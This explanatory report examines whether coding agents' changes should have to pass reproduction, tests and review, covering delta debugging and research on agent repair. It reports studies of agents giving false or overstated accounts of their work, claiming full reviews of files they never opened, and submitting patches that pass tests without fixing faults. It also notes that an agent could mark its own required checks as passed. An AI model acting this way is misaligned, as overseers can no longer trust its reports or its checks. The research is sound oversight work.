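# Tests, minimal reproductions and review for changes made by coding agents

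## What the checks are and the argument for requiring them

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits a code repository (a software project's files and their history), runs commands there and acts on the results. A person gives it a task in ordinary language and gets back changed code. Long before agents existed, programmers checked changes by reproducing the fault to be fixed, running automatic tests, and asking a colleague to read the change before it joined the main version. At that time, writing code usually took longer than reading it. With agents, reading often takes longer, and engineers now disagree over whether every change an agent makes should have to go through these checks.

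Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck. Forty-seven percent said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figures warrant some caution.

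### From task to release

For example, a small function might turn text such as "2024-02-29" into a date. Its table of month lengths gives February 28 days, so it rejects 29 February even in leap years. A user complains, and a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) hands the complaint to a coding agent.

The agent searches the repository for the function, reads the code around it, perhaps runs it on the date from the complaint, and edits a file. The model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. According to *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the conference organiser AI Engineer, this separates an agent from a fixed workflow. The edits produce a diff, which is the list of lines added and removed. Here the diff might replace a single line, changing 28 to 29. That fix would be wrong, because the parser would then accept 29 February 2023, a date that never existed.

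Next the agent, or the person running it, opens a pull request. This starts continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the program with the change and runs the project's automatic tests, called the test suite. DORA's *Continuous integration*, from a research programme on software delivery, explains that this is done because a change to a single file can look self-contained and still have side effects elsewhere. Large projects do not run every test at this stage. Tannenbaum, in *Continuous Integration*, explains that Google's rule of thumb is to run only fast and reliable tests before a change is merged, because waiting for the rest would take up too much of engineers' time. The slower tests run afterwards, and Google accepts that it will have to undo some changes.

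Then somebody other than the author reads the diff. Google requires this for almost every change, however small. The author uploads the diff with a description, then reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the code and someone trained in the programming language's style must also approve it, though one person often fills all three roles.

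Hosting services can block a change from being merged into the main code until certain conditions are met. A check that must succeed first is called a required check, but the default settings make the requirement weaker than it sounds. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check that CI skipped counts as satisfied, and project administrators can bypass the rules unless someone turns on the option that applies the rules to them. New commits cancel an earlier approval only if the project chooses that setting. Anyone with write access, including an automated tool, can set a check's result unless the project has named one application as its source. A coding agent with write access might therefore be able, in principle, to mark its own required checks as passed.

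A change lands before it is released to users. At Google, an automated process gathers landed changes into a release candidate, which goes through larger tests, and teams may try it on a small share of live traffic before releasing it fully. So even if every check before landing misses a fault, it can still be caught before it reaches most users.

### Fixes, features and rewrites

What counts as correct depends on the task, and so does the oracle, the testers' term for whatever is used to judge whether a program's output is right.

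Fixing a fault means making the program behave as it already should have. The parser is correct when it accepts 29 February 2024, still rejects 29 February 2023, and everything that depends on it works as before. The oracle here is the calendar, which gives a clearer rule than most faults have. A year has a 29 February if it is divisible by four, except that century years must be divisible by 400, so 2000 had one and 2100 will not.

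When a feature adds new behaviour, someone has to write acceptance criteria, the testable conditions that the feature must meet. If users also want to type "29 Feb 2024", for example, nothing in the old program settles whether "29 feb" or "29 février" should work. An agent can learn how the parser works by reading the repository, but not what users should be able to type, and a feature can pass every test while resting on a wrong guess about that.

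A rewrite replaces code but keeps its behaviour, for instance by translating the parser into another language. It is correct if the new version gives the same output as the old one for the same input. The old version serves as the oracle, since anyone can run it on any input. A faithful rewrite of the faulty parser therefore still rejects 29 February, and the repair belongs in a separate change. Rewrites can also be enormous, as when Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved from the language Zig to Rust.

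A rule that agents must first reproduce the fault applies directly only to fixes, because new features and rewrites do not start from a fault. The nearest equivalent for a feature is a test of the new behaviour that fails until the feature exists. For a rewrite, it is a comparison of the old and new versions on the same inputs.

### What each check can show

A reproduction shows that the fault exists and that a known input triggers it. Running the parser on "2024-02-29" and getting an error is a reproduction. A test written from it fails before the fix and should pass afterwards. Researchers call this a fail-to-pass test, and they call a test that guards behaviour which already worked a pass-to-pass test. If nobody saw the reproduction test fail on the old code, its success on the new code is no evidence that the change fixed anything. Reproduction also guards against fixing the wrong thing.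 If a web form rejects the date before the parser receives it, for example, repairing the parser won't help the user.

A test checks whether the program gives the result its writer expected for the inputs its writer chose. Changing 28 to 29 passes the reproduction test, and it passes the whole suite too unless the suite includes a year without a leap day. Researchers on automatic program repair call a change that passes the tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is right. More tests do not help if their expected results are wrong. For example, an agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year may write a test in which 29 February 2100 is valid, and that test will pass. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes how incorrect patches can pass the tests in practice, when an agent makes a false claim about the code while working and the tests don't cover the resulting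 defect.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different valid solution fails. AI Engineer cites a benchmark task in which the instructions showed one leading space but the hidden tests required two.

Review covers what nobody has written down as a test. A reviewer can ask whether the change does what the user wanted, whether the design suits the rest of the code, and what is missing. Someone who knows the calendar would see that "divides by four" is wrong for 2100 and ask why there is no test for that year. Google regards catching errors as a secondary benefit of review and gives more weight to whether other engineers can understand the code, now and years later, which tests don't measure. But a reviewer sees mainly the diff. If a billing module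 uses the same table of month lengths, changing February's length to 29 will alter every February invoice. A person reading that one changed line could easily miss the effect, but a test of the invoices would catch it.

### The argument for requiring them

The case for making the checks a condition of landing runs as follows.

1. Coding agents produce plausible but wrong changes often enough to matter. (Empirical, apart from "enough to matter".)
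2. Each check catches errors that the others miss. (Empirical.)
3. Errors cost less to catch before landing than after. (Empirical.)
4. An agent's own report that the work is done is not enough evidence. (Partly empirical: how often reports are wrong is a matter of fact, how much evidence is enough is a judgement.)

Therefore projects should require the checks.

The most direct evidence of how often agents write changes that look right but are wrong comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs with tests attached. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.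 After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that about half of the agents' test-passing changes would not have been merged. Some of those rejections were for poor style, so the share that was wrong is lower than half. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from late 2025.

Agents have improved a good deal since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 its own agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. The figure was 25% for code that serves models to users. These numbers don't measure how often agents make wrong changes that look right, so they bear on the premise only indirectly. More directly, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reporting on the same assessment, notes that apparently completed assignments can contain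 mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. How many such mistakes are "enough to matter" depends on the software, since a payroll system can tolerate fewer than a hobbyist's calendar.

**Whether the checks catch different errors.** If users report a fault in a program that passes its tests, the tests missed that fault. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied five repair agents on 500 tasks and found patches that passed the existing tests without fixing the root cause. The agents also often failed to reproduce the fault they were supposed to fix. They ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert reviewed agents' fixes to LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, and judged some of them invalid although they had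 passed every test.

Tests catch problems that no reviewer could be expected to notice. Tannenbaum describes two changes to different files, each harmless alone, that together break a test. At Google's scale, this happens most days. It is still unclear how much a compulsory reproduction adds when a project already has a good test suite and an attentive reviewer.

**Effects of catching errors late.** Tannenbaum says the work and disruption a fault causes grow almost exponentially the later someone catches it. An engineer who has never seen the change has to work out what went wrong, the author has to recall what the change was for, and the fault gets in the way of colleagues or users in the meantime. Google also cites a study at IBM in which defects discovered earlier took less time to fix. This evidence is about human authors. An agent might repair a late fault in minutes, which would weaken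 the premise that late faults are worse, or it might start a fresh session with no record of why the code looks as it does, which would strengthen it. The premise also doesn't justify running every possible check before landing a change, and Google itself postpones the slow tests.

Coding agents usually finish with a message describing what they did, and these reports are often inaccurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn when users challenged them, overstated success was by far the most common problem. In one case, a user complained of missing database tables, and the agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist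 when they were needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code skipped any block of database commands that began with a comment, and because every block did, it created no tables.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, each small enough for the model to take in at once. In 68% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80% of those runs its final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

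Submitting work is also weak evidence that the task is solved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of trials in which a model submitted work every time, and an outside check found the task solved in 44% of cases. Agents' reports of partial completion or failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion, though the numbers are small. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

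Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the errors caught justify the time the checks take, including time spent on changes that were already correct. There must also be a reason to prefer a fixed rule to a maintainer's judgement in each case, because a fixed rule requires the same checks for a spelling correction in one of the parser's comments as for a rewrite of the whole calendar library.

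## Reproducing a fault in a minimal environment

A project that wants agents to reproduce a fault before fixing it has to decide what counts as a reproduction. An agent's claim that it reproduced the fault shouldn't be enough, because agents' reports of their own work are often wrong.

### What counts as a reproduction

A reproduction is a procedure that makes the reported failure happen again. It consists of an input, a version of the program, an environment, the commands to run and some way of recognising the failure. People easily forget the last of these. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting vulnerabilities, asks for both a way to trigger the problem and a way to confirm that it happened. Programmers call the script or file that triggers the failure a reproducer or, in security work, a proof of concept.

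A reproduction test reproduces a fault as an automatic fail-to-pass test, which fails before the fix and passes after it. An agent that writes the test before the fix can check only that it fails, because the fixed code doesn't exist yet.

A minimal reproduction is the smallest known input and environment that still trigger the fault. Suppose the user who complained about the date parser had uploaded a spreadsheet of 4,000 rows through a web form. Uploading it again to the same release and getting the same error would reproduce the fault, but a minimal reproduction would just call the parser directly on "2024-02-29".

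A stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program failed, is not a reproduction because nobody can rerun it. It also shows only where the program stopped, which may be far from the mistake. Suppose a date parser gives an error for 29 February 2024, and a bad fix makes it return 1 March 2024. A script that only prints the parser's output will now print a date instead of an error, and an agent looking only for errors will take this as success. The script needs an assertion, a line that fails unless the result is 29 February 2024.

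A regression test stays in the suite to catch the fault if it returns, and someone may write it only after the fix. It may contain the same code as a reproduction test, so one test can serve both purposes. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) report from Google that developers want a reproduction test inside an agent's patch because it gives them more confidence in the fix.

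### Failing before, passing after

Running a reproduction test on the old code, applying the fix and running the test again is a small controlled experiment. If only the code changed between the runs, the code change made the failure go away for that input. Finding a plausible mistake by reading the code doesn't provide this evidence. *The Reproduce-First Rule (and the Fix That Doesn't Fix)* (Bob, 2026), a post on an autonomous coding agent's blog, describes fixes that landed with every test passing but left the original fault untouched, because the guessed cause was two layers away from the real one. This is one agent's account, but it shows the mistake that the experiment guards against.

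Comparing runs before and after an edit tests the edit only if nothing else changed. An agent that edits the parser and also reinstalls a library between the two runs can't tell which change fixed the failure. If it then undoes only the edit and the failure returns, it knows the edit was needed.

A test can pass because an agent has hidden the symptom without fixing the fault. For example, an agent might make the parser return 28 February whenever it would otherwise report an invalid day, which would pass a test that only checks for errors. Asserting the exact date catches this, but not a fix that treats the string "2024-02-29" as a special case, so a few similar inputs, such as 29 February 2028, are also worth testing.

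The test may also have failed at first for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelt file name or a missing library. To reduce this risk, the system in Ahmed and Shinnar's *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) runs each new test on the old code and has a model compare the log with the bug report. If the model judges that the test failed for the wrong reason, it rewrites the test, up to ten times. On 250 Java issues, the system produced a test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it in 43.6% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2. Newer models probably do better. However, these figures may include tests that never trigger the fault, because the benchmark counts a build error as a failure. Java won't build a test that calls a function which doesn't exist yet, so a test can "fail" on the old code just by naming a function that the fix will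 add.

### Delta debugging

Failing inputs are often much larger than they need to be. In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla browser had more than 370 open bug reports waiting for someone to simplify them, and they offered T-shirts to volunteers who helped. Hildebrandt and Zeller automated this simplification with a method called delta debugging in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000) and developed it further in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002).

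The minimising algorithm, ddmin, needs an input divided into elements (lines, characters or user actions, for instance) and an automatic test with three possible results. "Fail" means the original failure occurred, and "pass" means it didn't. "Unresolved" means the run was inconclusive, perhaps because the shortened file is no longer valid. The whole input must fail and the empty input must pass.

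1. Split the input into *n* pieces of about equal size, starting with *n* = 2, and test each piece alone. If one fails, keep only that piece and start again with *n* = 2.
2. If none fails, test the input with one piece left out, for each piece in turn. If the failure still occurs, discard the piece that was missing and continue with *n* − 1 pieces, or two if that is more.
3. If that doesn't produce a failure either, double *n* (up to one element per piece) and return to step 1.
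4. Stop when every piece is a single element and no test in steps 1 and 2 fails.

Suppose a calendar program crashes while importing a file of eight lines. Line 3 sets the time zone to Auckland, and line 6 holds an event at 00:30 on 1 March 2024. In Universal Time that event falls on 29 February, a day the program's table of month lengths wrongly omits. Without line 3, the program assumes Universal Time and the date stays in March, so the crash needs both lines.

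| Run | Lines remaining | Lines tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–8 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both pass, so split into four |
| 3–6 | 1–8 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | All pass |
| 7 | 1–8 | 3–8 | Fails: discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3–8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Passes |
| 9 | 3–8 | 3–6 | Fails: discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3–6 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All pass |
| 14 | 3–6 | 4, 5, 6 | Passes |
| 15 | 3–6 | 3, 5, 6 | Fails: discard 4 |
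| 16 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 6 | Fails: discard 5 |

Lines 3 and 6 each passed alone in runs 10 and 13, so the algorithm stops. It took 16 runs, plus two at the start to confirm that the whole file fails and an empty one passes. The algorithm calls for 34 tests in this example, but 18 repeat earlier ones, so a tool can look up their results.

Testing every smaller combination of eight lines would take 255 tests. Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that ddmin needs at most *k*² + 3*k* tests for an input of *k* elements, or 88 for eight lines. If a single element causes the failure on its own, 2 log₂ *k* tests are enough, or six for eight lines.

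The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear, although the failure might remain if two were removed at once. For example, if a file contains an irrelevant pair of brackets, deleting only one makes the file invalid, so ddmin may keep both even though the failure would still occur without the pair.

In trials, ddmin reduced 95 user actions that crashed Mozilla to three, and 896 lines of a web page to one. The two reductions took 139 test runs, or 35 minutes on a PC of the time. A C program that crashed the GCC compiler shrank from 755 characters to 188 in two runs, but took 731 more to reach 77, because ddmin didn't use the rules of C and many of the versions it tried weren't valid programs. Later versions of the algorithm need fewer runs because they are better at selecting what to remove. *WDD* (2024), for instance, weights each element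 by its size, because a larger element is more likely to contain the cause.

A coding agent can write the test and leave the search for a smaller failing case to a conventional reduction tool, which needs no further calls to the model. The test has to check for the original failure, because if it accepts any crash, the reduction can end at a different fault.

### Shrinking the environment

The same approach works for the environment. Hildebrandt and Zeller allow an element to be anything that influences the program's run, and in his slides *Simplifying Problems*, Zeller applies the idea to a failure's surroundings and the steps leading up to it. The method is to leave out one circumstance and run the program again. If the failure still occurs, that circumstance was irrelevant.

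It helps to start by matching software versions, because the fault may be in a library and a fresh installation may fetch a release that has already fixed it. Pinning versions, which means recording the exact release of every library, makes each installation fetch the same ones. A container goes further by packaging the program with its libraries and the operating system's files. It still uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault that depends on the kernel or the processor may not show up on another machine.

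Next, the agent can try to reproduce the fault without the other programs. A web service might consist of a server, a database and several background workers. If the parser still fails when one process calls it directly, the agent can leave out the rest of the service, and the test takes milliseconds.

The correct output can depend on the current date. Suppose the parser fills in the current year when a user types "29 Feb". It should accept the input in 2024 and reject it in 2026. If a user reported a wrong rejection in 2024, an agent that tries to reproduce it in 2026 will see a correct rejection both before and after a good fix, and may conclude that the fix failed. The test has to set the clock to 2024.

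Programs that use random numbers need a fixed seed, the starting value from which they generate the sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence, so a shuffle that triggers the fault recurs on every run. But a fix may change how many random numbers the program draws before the shuffle. That seed then no longer produces the order that triggered the fault, and the test passes even if the fault remains. It is safer to try many seeds after the fix.

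The reduced setup might reproduce a different fault from the one the user encountered, so it is worth keeping the original failing case and running it again with the fix in place.

### Faults that resist reproduction

According to Bob's post, the most common reason for skipping this step is that it's difficult, since setting up the failure might take five minutes while editing the code takes ten seconds. Some faults would take longer than five minutes to reproduce.

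If an intermittent fault appears in 5% of runs, five clean runs are weak evidence that a fix works, because a useless fix would produce them 77% of the time (0.95⁵). It takes 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 if the fault appears in 1% of runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent. When nobody can trigger the fault on demand, comparing failure rates over many runs before and after the fix can replace a single reproduction. Delta debugging still works in a limited way. It removes elements only if the fault appears without them, so a run that passes by chance can leave unnecessary elements in the result but can't cause an essential one to be removed.

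In a race condition, the result depends on which of two threads (parts of a program running at the same time) acts first. For example, two requests might both read a counter at 10 and both write back 11. Repeating the requests may never produce this order, but a test can force it by making one thread wait until the other has read the counter. If that isn't possible, a race detector, which monitors memory access, can show that two threads used the same data without coordination. This is good evidence that a race exists, but weaker evidence that it caused the user's failure. Adding log messages can change the timing enough to make the fault disappear.

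Some faults appear only with production data or under heavy load. For faults that depend on production data, the team can use a recorded request as the input after replacing the personal details and checking that the request still fails. For faults that appear under load, a tool can send requests to the old and new versions at increasing rates and compare the rates at which errors begin. If neither method is possible, the team can release the fix to a small share of users and compare their error rate with everyone else's over the same hours. This comparison shows whether errors fell but gives less evidence of why.

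In software built around a language model, some faults appear only after the model produces a particular output, which it may not produce again. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) recommends collecting the model's output, the arguments it passed to tools, the state of its context and the log of tool calls. Developers can then feed the recorded output back into the surrounding program without calling the model.

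If removing part of the environment makes a fault disappear, something in that part mattered. The 2002 version of delta debugging can also isolate the difference between a failing case and a passing one, such as the full environment and the reduced one. If the fault depends on something as fragile as memory layout, the larger environment may have to serve as the reproduction, which is inconvenient but still valid.

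An assistant can't always reproduce a bug. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for AI tools and the people using them, requires an assistant to try to build a reproducer for any bug that isn't trivial. If it can't, it must say so explicitly, and it may check its fix by repeating the complete analysis of the code instead. That is a weak substitute, because a model that misread the code once may misread it the same way again.

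### What helps an agent work from a bug report

*What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 features of bug reports with the results of 87 repair agents on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified, 37,671 outcomes in all. The study measured whether agents fixed the fault, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they reproduced it. Agents succeeded more often when the report included a reproduction script, a suggested fix, code from the repository or the location of the fault, and less often when the report was longer. Steps to reproduce written in prose, which people have long valued, contributed little.

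Vaughan, in a summary with the same title, gives odds ratios for an agent solving an issue of 2.52 when the report includes a reproduction script (95% interval 1.41 to 4.51) and 3.61 when it suggests a fix. If an agent would otherwise solve an issue half the time, an odds ratio of 2.52 implies a solve rate of about 72%. That probably overstates the effect of adding a script, since people who supply scripts may also describe faults more clearly. When *ReProAgent* (2026) gave automatically generated reproduction tests to one repair agent, the agent solved 327 of 500 issues, up only from 317, though some of the tests may have been wrong.

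Khatib and colleagues also altered reports while keeping the task the same. Deleting either the clues to the fault's location or the expected behaviour made both models they tested perform worse. With this information missing, Qwen searched more widely and sometimes ran out of turns, while Gemma settled early on a plausible reading and based its patch on that. According to Vaughan, removing only the section headings lowered Qwen's success rate by 30.4 percentage points and Gemma's by 9.6. The baseline was 100%, which suggests that it included only issues the model had already solved with the full report. Some of those would fail on a second attempt even with the headings, so these figures probably overstate the effect of removing them.

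Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, ran three models on 441 bug reports from the same benchmark. Reproduction steps had no statistically significant association with success, but the estimate was very uncertain, partly because 85% of the reports contained such steps, leaving few without them for comparison. They then removed one kind of information at a time from 65 reports that contained every kind. Removing the reproduction steps and expected behaviour together made no significant difference, while removing suggested fixes did.

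These results may be explained by agents benefiting from something they can run, while often being able to work out written steps for themselves. In a bug report, a short script and a file name are probably more useful than a careful narrative. A suggested fix also helps, but it can lead the agent to skip the reproduction, and then nothing will show the mistake if the suggestion is wrong.

### Requiring reproducers from reporters

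Maintainers have begun to demand reproducers from the people and agents who report faults. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. That share had recovered to about 16% by April.

The Linux kernel has one of the strictest rules on reproducers. Its developers call a reproducer "absolutely necessary" in any security report, and they don't accept a reproducer supplied only as a compiled program. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (May 2026) proposed extra requirements for AI-assisted reports, arguing that unverified ones waste maintainers' time. Reporters who use AI must now make sure their tool provides a reproducer and test it thoroughly. Kernel developers treat any bug found with AI as already public, because several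 researchers often find the same one on the same day, so reporters should share the reproducer only if maintainers ask for it.

Other organisations have similar rules. GitHub expects a working proof of concept from anyone applying to its bounty programme (*Raising the bar*). According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google wants stronger proof for its open-source programme, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. The web framework Django had an earlier policy, quoted by Willison (2025), that people using AI must verify that the vulnerability is real and reproducible.

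The kernel's instructions also state that an issue nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and therefore not a security bug. That goes too far, because an attacker with more time or better hardware may be able to trigger a race condition that the reporter could not. The rule is easier to defend as a way to decide which reports volunteers should spend time on.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that reproducers help distinguish valid bug reports from invalid ones. They used a language model to label 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports with a clear verdict, those from people who had used AI to reproduce or test the fault had 2.25 times the odds of being valid (95% interval 1.16 to 4.38). Using AI to write the report made no detectable difference. Trying to reproduce a bug gives people a chance to notice that it doesn't exist, but people who try may also be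 more careful in other ways.

A reproducer also needs checking. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 explicitly AI-generated reproducers (24%), compared with 5% of the others. A post from the Eclipse Foundation warns that an AI-written report may include a proof of concept that looks convincing at first glance. It recommends recording whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning.

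Liu and colleagues reduced the reproducers for 53 bugs that AI had found, reran them on the latest version and had people check for misuse of the code before submitting the bugs. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not decided on the rest. All 53 came from fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, so each fault it finds comes with an input that triggers it. About half of the AI-discovered bugs in their larger dataset came from reading source code, and for those the reporter has to construct the triggering input.

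## Whether reproducing first improves agents' fixes

Reproducers help maintainers separate real bug reports from false ones, but that doesn't show that agents write better fixes when they have to reproduce the fault first. Few researchers have run the obvious experiment, which is to test one agent on the same faults with and without that requirement. Most have varied a related factor, such as the number of tests an agent writes or the quality of its reproduction test.

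### Test first or test last

Cheng and colleagues at Google ran the closest study to a direct comparison, giving an agent 120 human-reported bugs in six programming languages. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and attempted each bug 20 times under each of five instructions: write only a fix, only a reproduction test, both in any order, both with the test first, or both with the test last. A fix counted as plausible if it passed the hidden test that a human developer had written for the bug.

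Whether the agent wrote the test before or after the fix made almost no difference. It produced a plausible fix in 17% of attempts when it had to write the test first, and in 18% when it wrote the test last or chose the order itself. Asking for a test as well as a fix didn't reduce the number of bugs fixed or clearly increase it. When the agent could choose the order, it fixed eight bugs that it missed when writing only a fix, and missed four that it fixed when writing only a fix. In 11 of those 12 cases, the difference was one successful attempt in 20, so it may be luck.

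The agent mostly followed the instructions. Among attempts that edited any file, it edited a test first in 79% under the test-first instruction and 4% under the test-last one. But an agent can edit a test first without seeing it fail because of the fault. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes merely announcing a test-first procedure from running the test on the old code and having it fail because the behaviour is missing. Google did instruct the agent to confirm the failure. The stricter prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to check that the test "fails for the right reason".

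Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and each attempt was limited to 25 steps, some of which the agent used to write and repair tests. A stronger agent with more steps might benefit more from writing the test first, or might need it less.

Telling an agent to write tests first can also increase regressions. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent given this instruction, but not told which existing tests to check, had a regression rate of 9.94%, higher than the same agent without the instruction. An agent focused on making one new test pass may give less attention to the existing ones.

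*ReProAgent* provides the best evidence that reproducing first improves fixes. In one experiment, a deliberately simple repair system received the results of automatically generated reproduction tests and used them to revise its patches. The number of issues it solved rose from 194 to 226 on SWE-bench Verified and from 99 to 120 on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. A more capable agent might gain less.

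### Writing more tests or fewer

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, asked whether it matters how often an agent writes tests. They ran six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works only through the command line. Its standard prompt suggests testing edge cases, but the model doesn't have to.

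| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 89.2% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote tests in only three of 500 tasks, yet its solve rate was within three percentage points of the best model's. This is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing tasks within one model is fairer. Claude wrote tests slightly more often in the tasks it solved (84.4%) than in those it failed (78.9%). But Claude may write tests more often on harder tasks, which would hide a benefit of testing.

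Chen and colleagues changed the agents' instructions, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file, and Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts. GPT-5.2 wrote tests in 322 tasks where it had previously written none. Its total stayed at 359 solved tasks, with 27 gained and 27 lost. Gemini's total fell from 371 to 366. Kimi stopped writing tests in 342 tasks, and its total fell from 317 to 304. DeepSeek stopped in 376 tasks, and its total fell from 300 to 291. None of the four models' results changed by a statistically significant amount.

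Tests had a larger effect on how much text the models read and produced. Kimi read 49% less text without tests and DeepSeek read 33% less, while GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more with them.

A small effect is still possible. Together, Kimi and DeepSeek solved 22 fewer tasks out of 1,000 (2.2 percentage points) when they weren't supposed to write tests. A rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 0.6. A two-point loss might be acceptable to a team that pays for every run but not to one that maintains a payroll system.

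This was also an experiment on writing tests rather than on reproducing faults. Chen and colleagues counted new files whose names follow the usual conventions for Python tests, which excludes a script called "reproduce.py" or a one-line command that calls the faulty function. GPT-5.2 may have reproduced many faults without writing anything they counted as a test.

The tests that Chen and colleagues counted were mostly for inspecting the program's behavior. Every model that regularly wrote tests used more print statements than assertions. In the tasks that Claude solved with tests, its test files averaged 25 statements that printed a value from the running program and five assertions. Printing a value can help find a fault. If a date parser rejects 29 February, for example, printing the month length it used may reveal the mistake at once. But the model then has to judge whether the printed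 value is right, and it may judge wrongly for the same reason that it wrote a wrong fix. A reproduction test contains the expected result and must fail on the old code. Chen and colleagues didn't record whether the agents' tests failed on the old code. On average, the first test appeared more than a third of the way through a run, when the agent may already have begun editing.

They also looked for issues where tests might matter. Eight issues went from unsolved to solved when one model started writing tests, and from solved to unsolved when another model stopped. Most were fairly small bugs with a clear trigger and a precise expected result, the kind you would expect a reproduction test to help with. But eight is a small number, and issues at the edge of a model's ability switch between solved and unsolved from run to run anyway.

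### Better reproduction tests and runtime diagnosis

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses one of those eight issues as an example of a reproduction test that led an agent to an incomplete fix. Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text in a certain kind of field as escape codes. The fault affected two pieces of code, one for the editable form and one for the read-only page. The reproduction test covered only the form, so the agent repaired the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch. The read-only page still showed the codes.

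Guo and colleagues studied whether better reproduction tests would help an agent write a patch, rather than just check it afterwards. They ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Their version of the agent already tries to reproduce each bug before editing. In three other versions, a specialised test generator replaced that step, and the agent had to make the generated test pass.

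The original agent solved 74 of the 100 bugs, and the three versions with specialised test generators solved 71, 71 and 73. With so few bugs, these differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. The best generator produced a valid fail-to-pass test for 70 of the bugs, and on those the agent solved just two more than before. Each version seems to have solved two or three fewer bugs because of tests that still failed after the correct fix. Because the original agent also tries to reproduce bugs, the experiment compares better reproduction with ordinary reproduction, rather than with no reproduction at all.

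SWE-Doctor, the system that Guo and colleagues then built, uses reproduction differently:

1. A model lists the separate behaviours that the bug report asks for and writes a test for each. In the Django example, that could mean one test for the form and another for the read-only page.
2. An agent runs each test in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows the values it is working with. The agent records where the fault probably is, how it led to the failure, what other code a repair might affect and how to approach the repair. The system rejects any diagnosis that the agent reached without observing the running program.
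3. The repairing agent receives the list of behaviours and the diagnoses as information, and doesn't have to treat the tests as targets. Before submitting, it goes through the list again to look for anything it has missed.

Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor solved 75.7% of 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, against 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On 107 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, SWE-Doctor solved 59.4% and mini-SWE-agent 50.5%. SWE-Doctor also cost more per bug, averaging $0.43 against $0.23 on the first set and $0.64 against $0.52 on the second.

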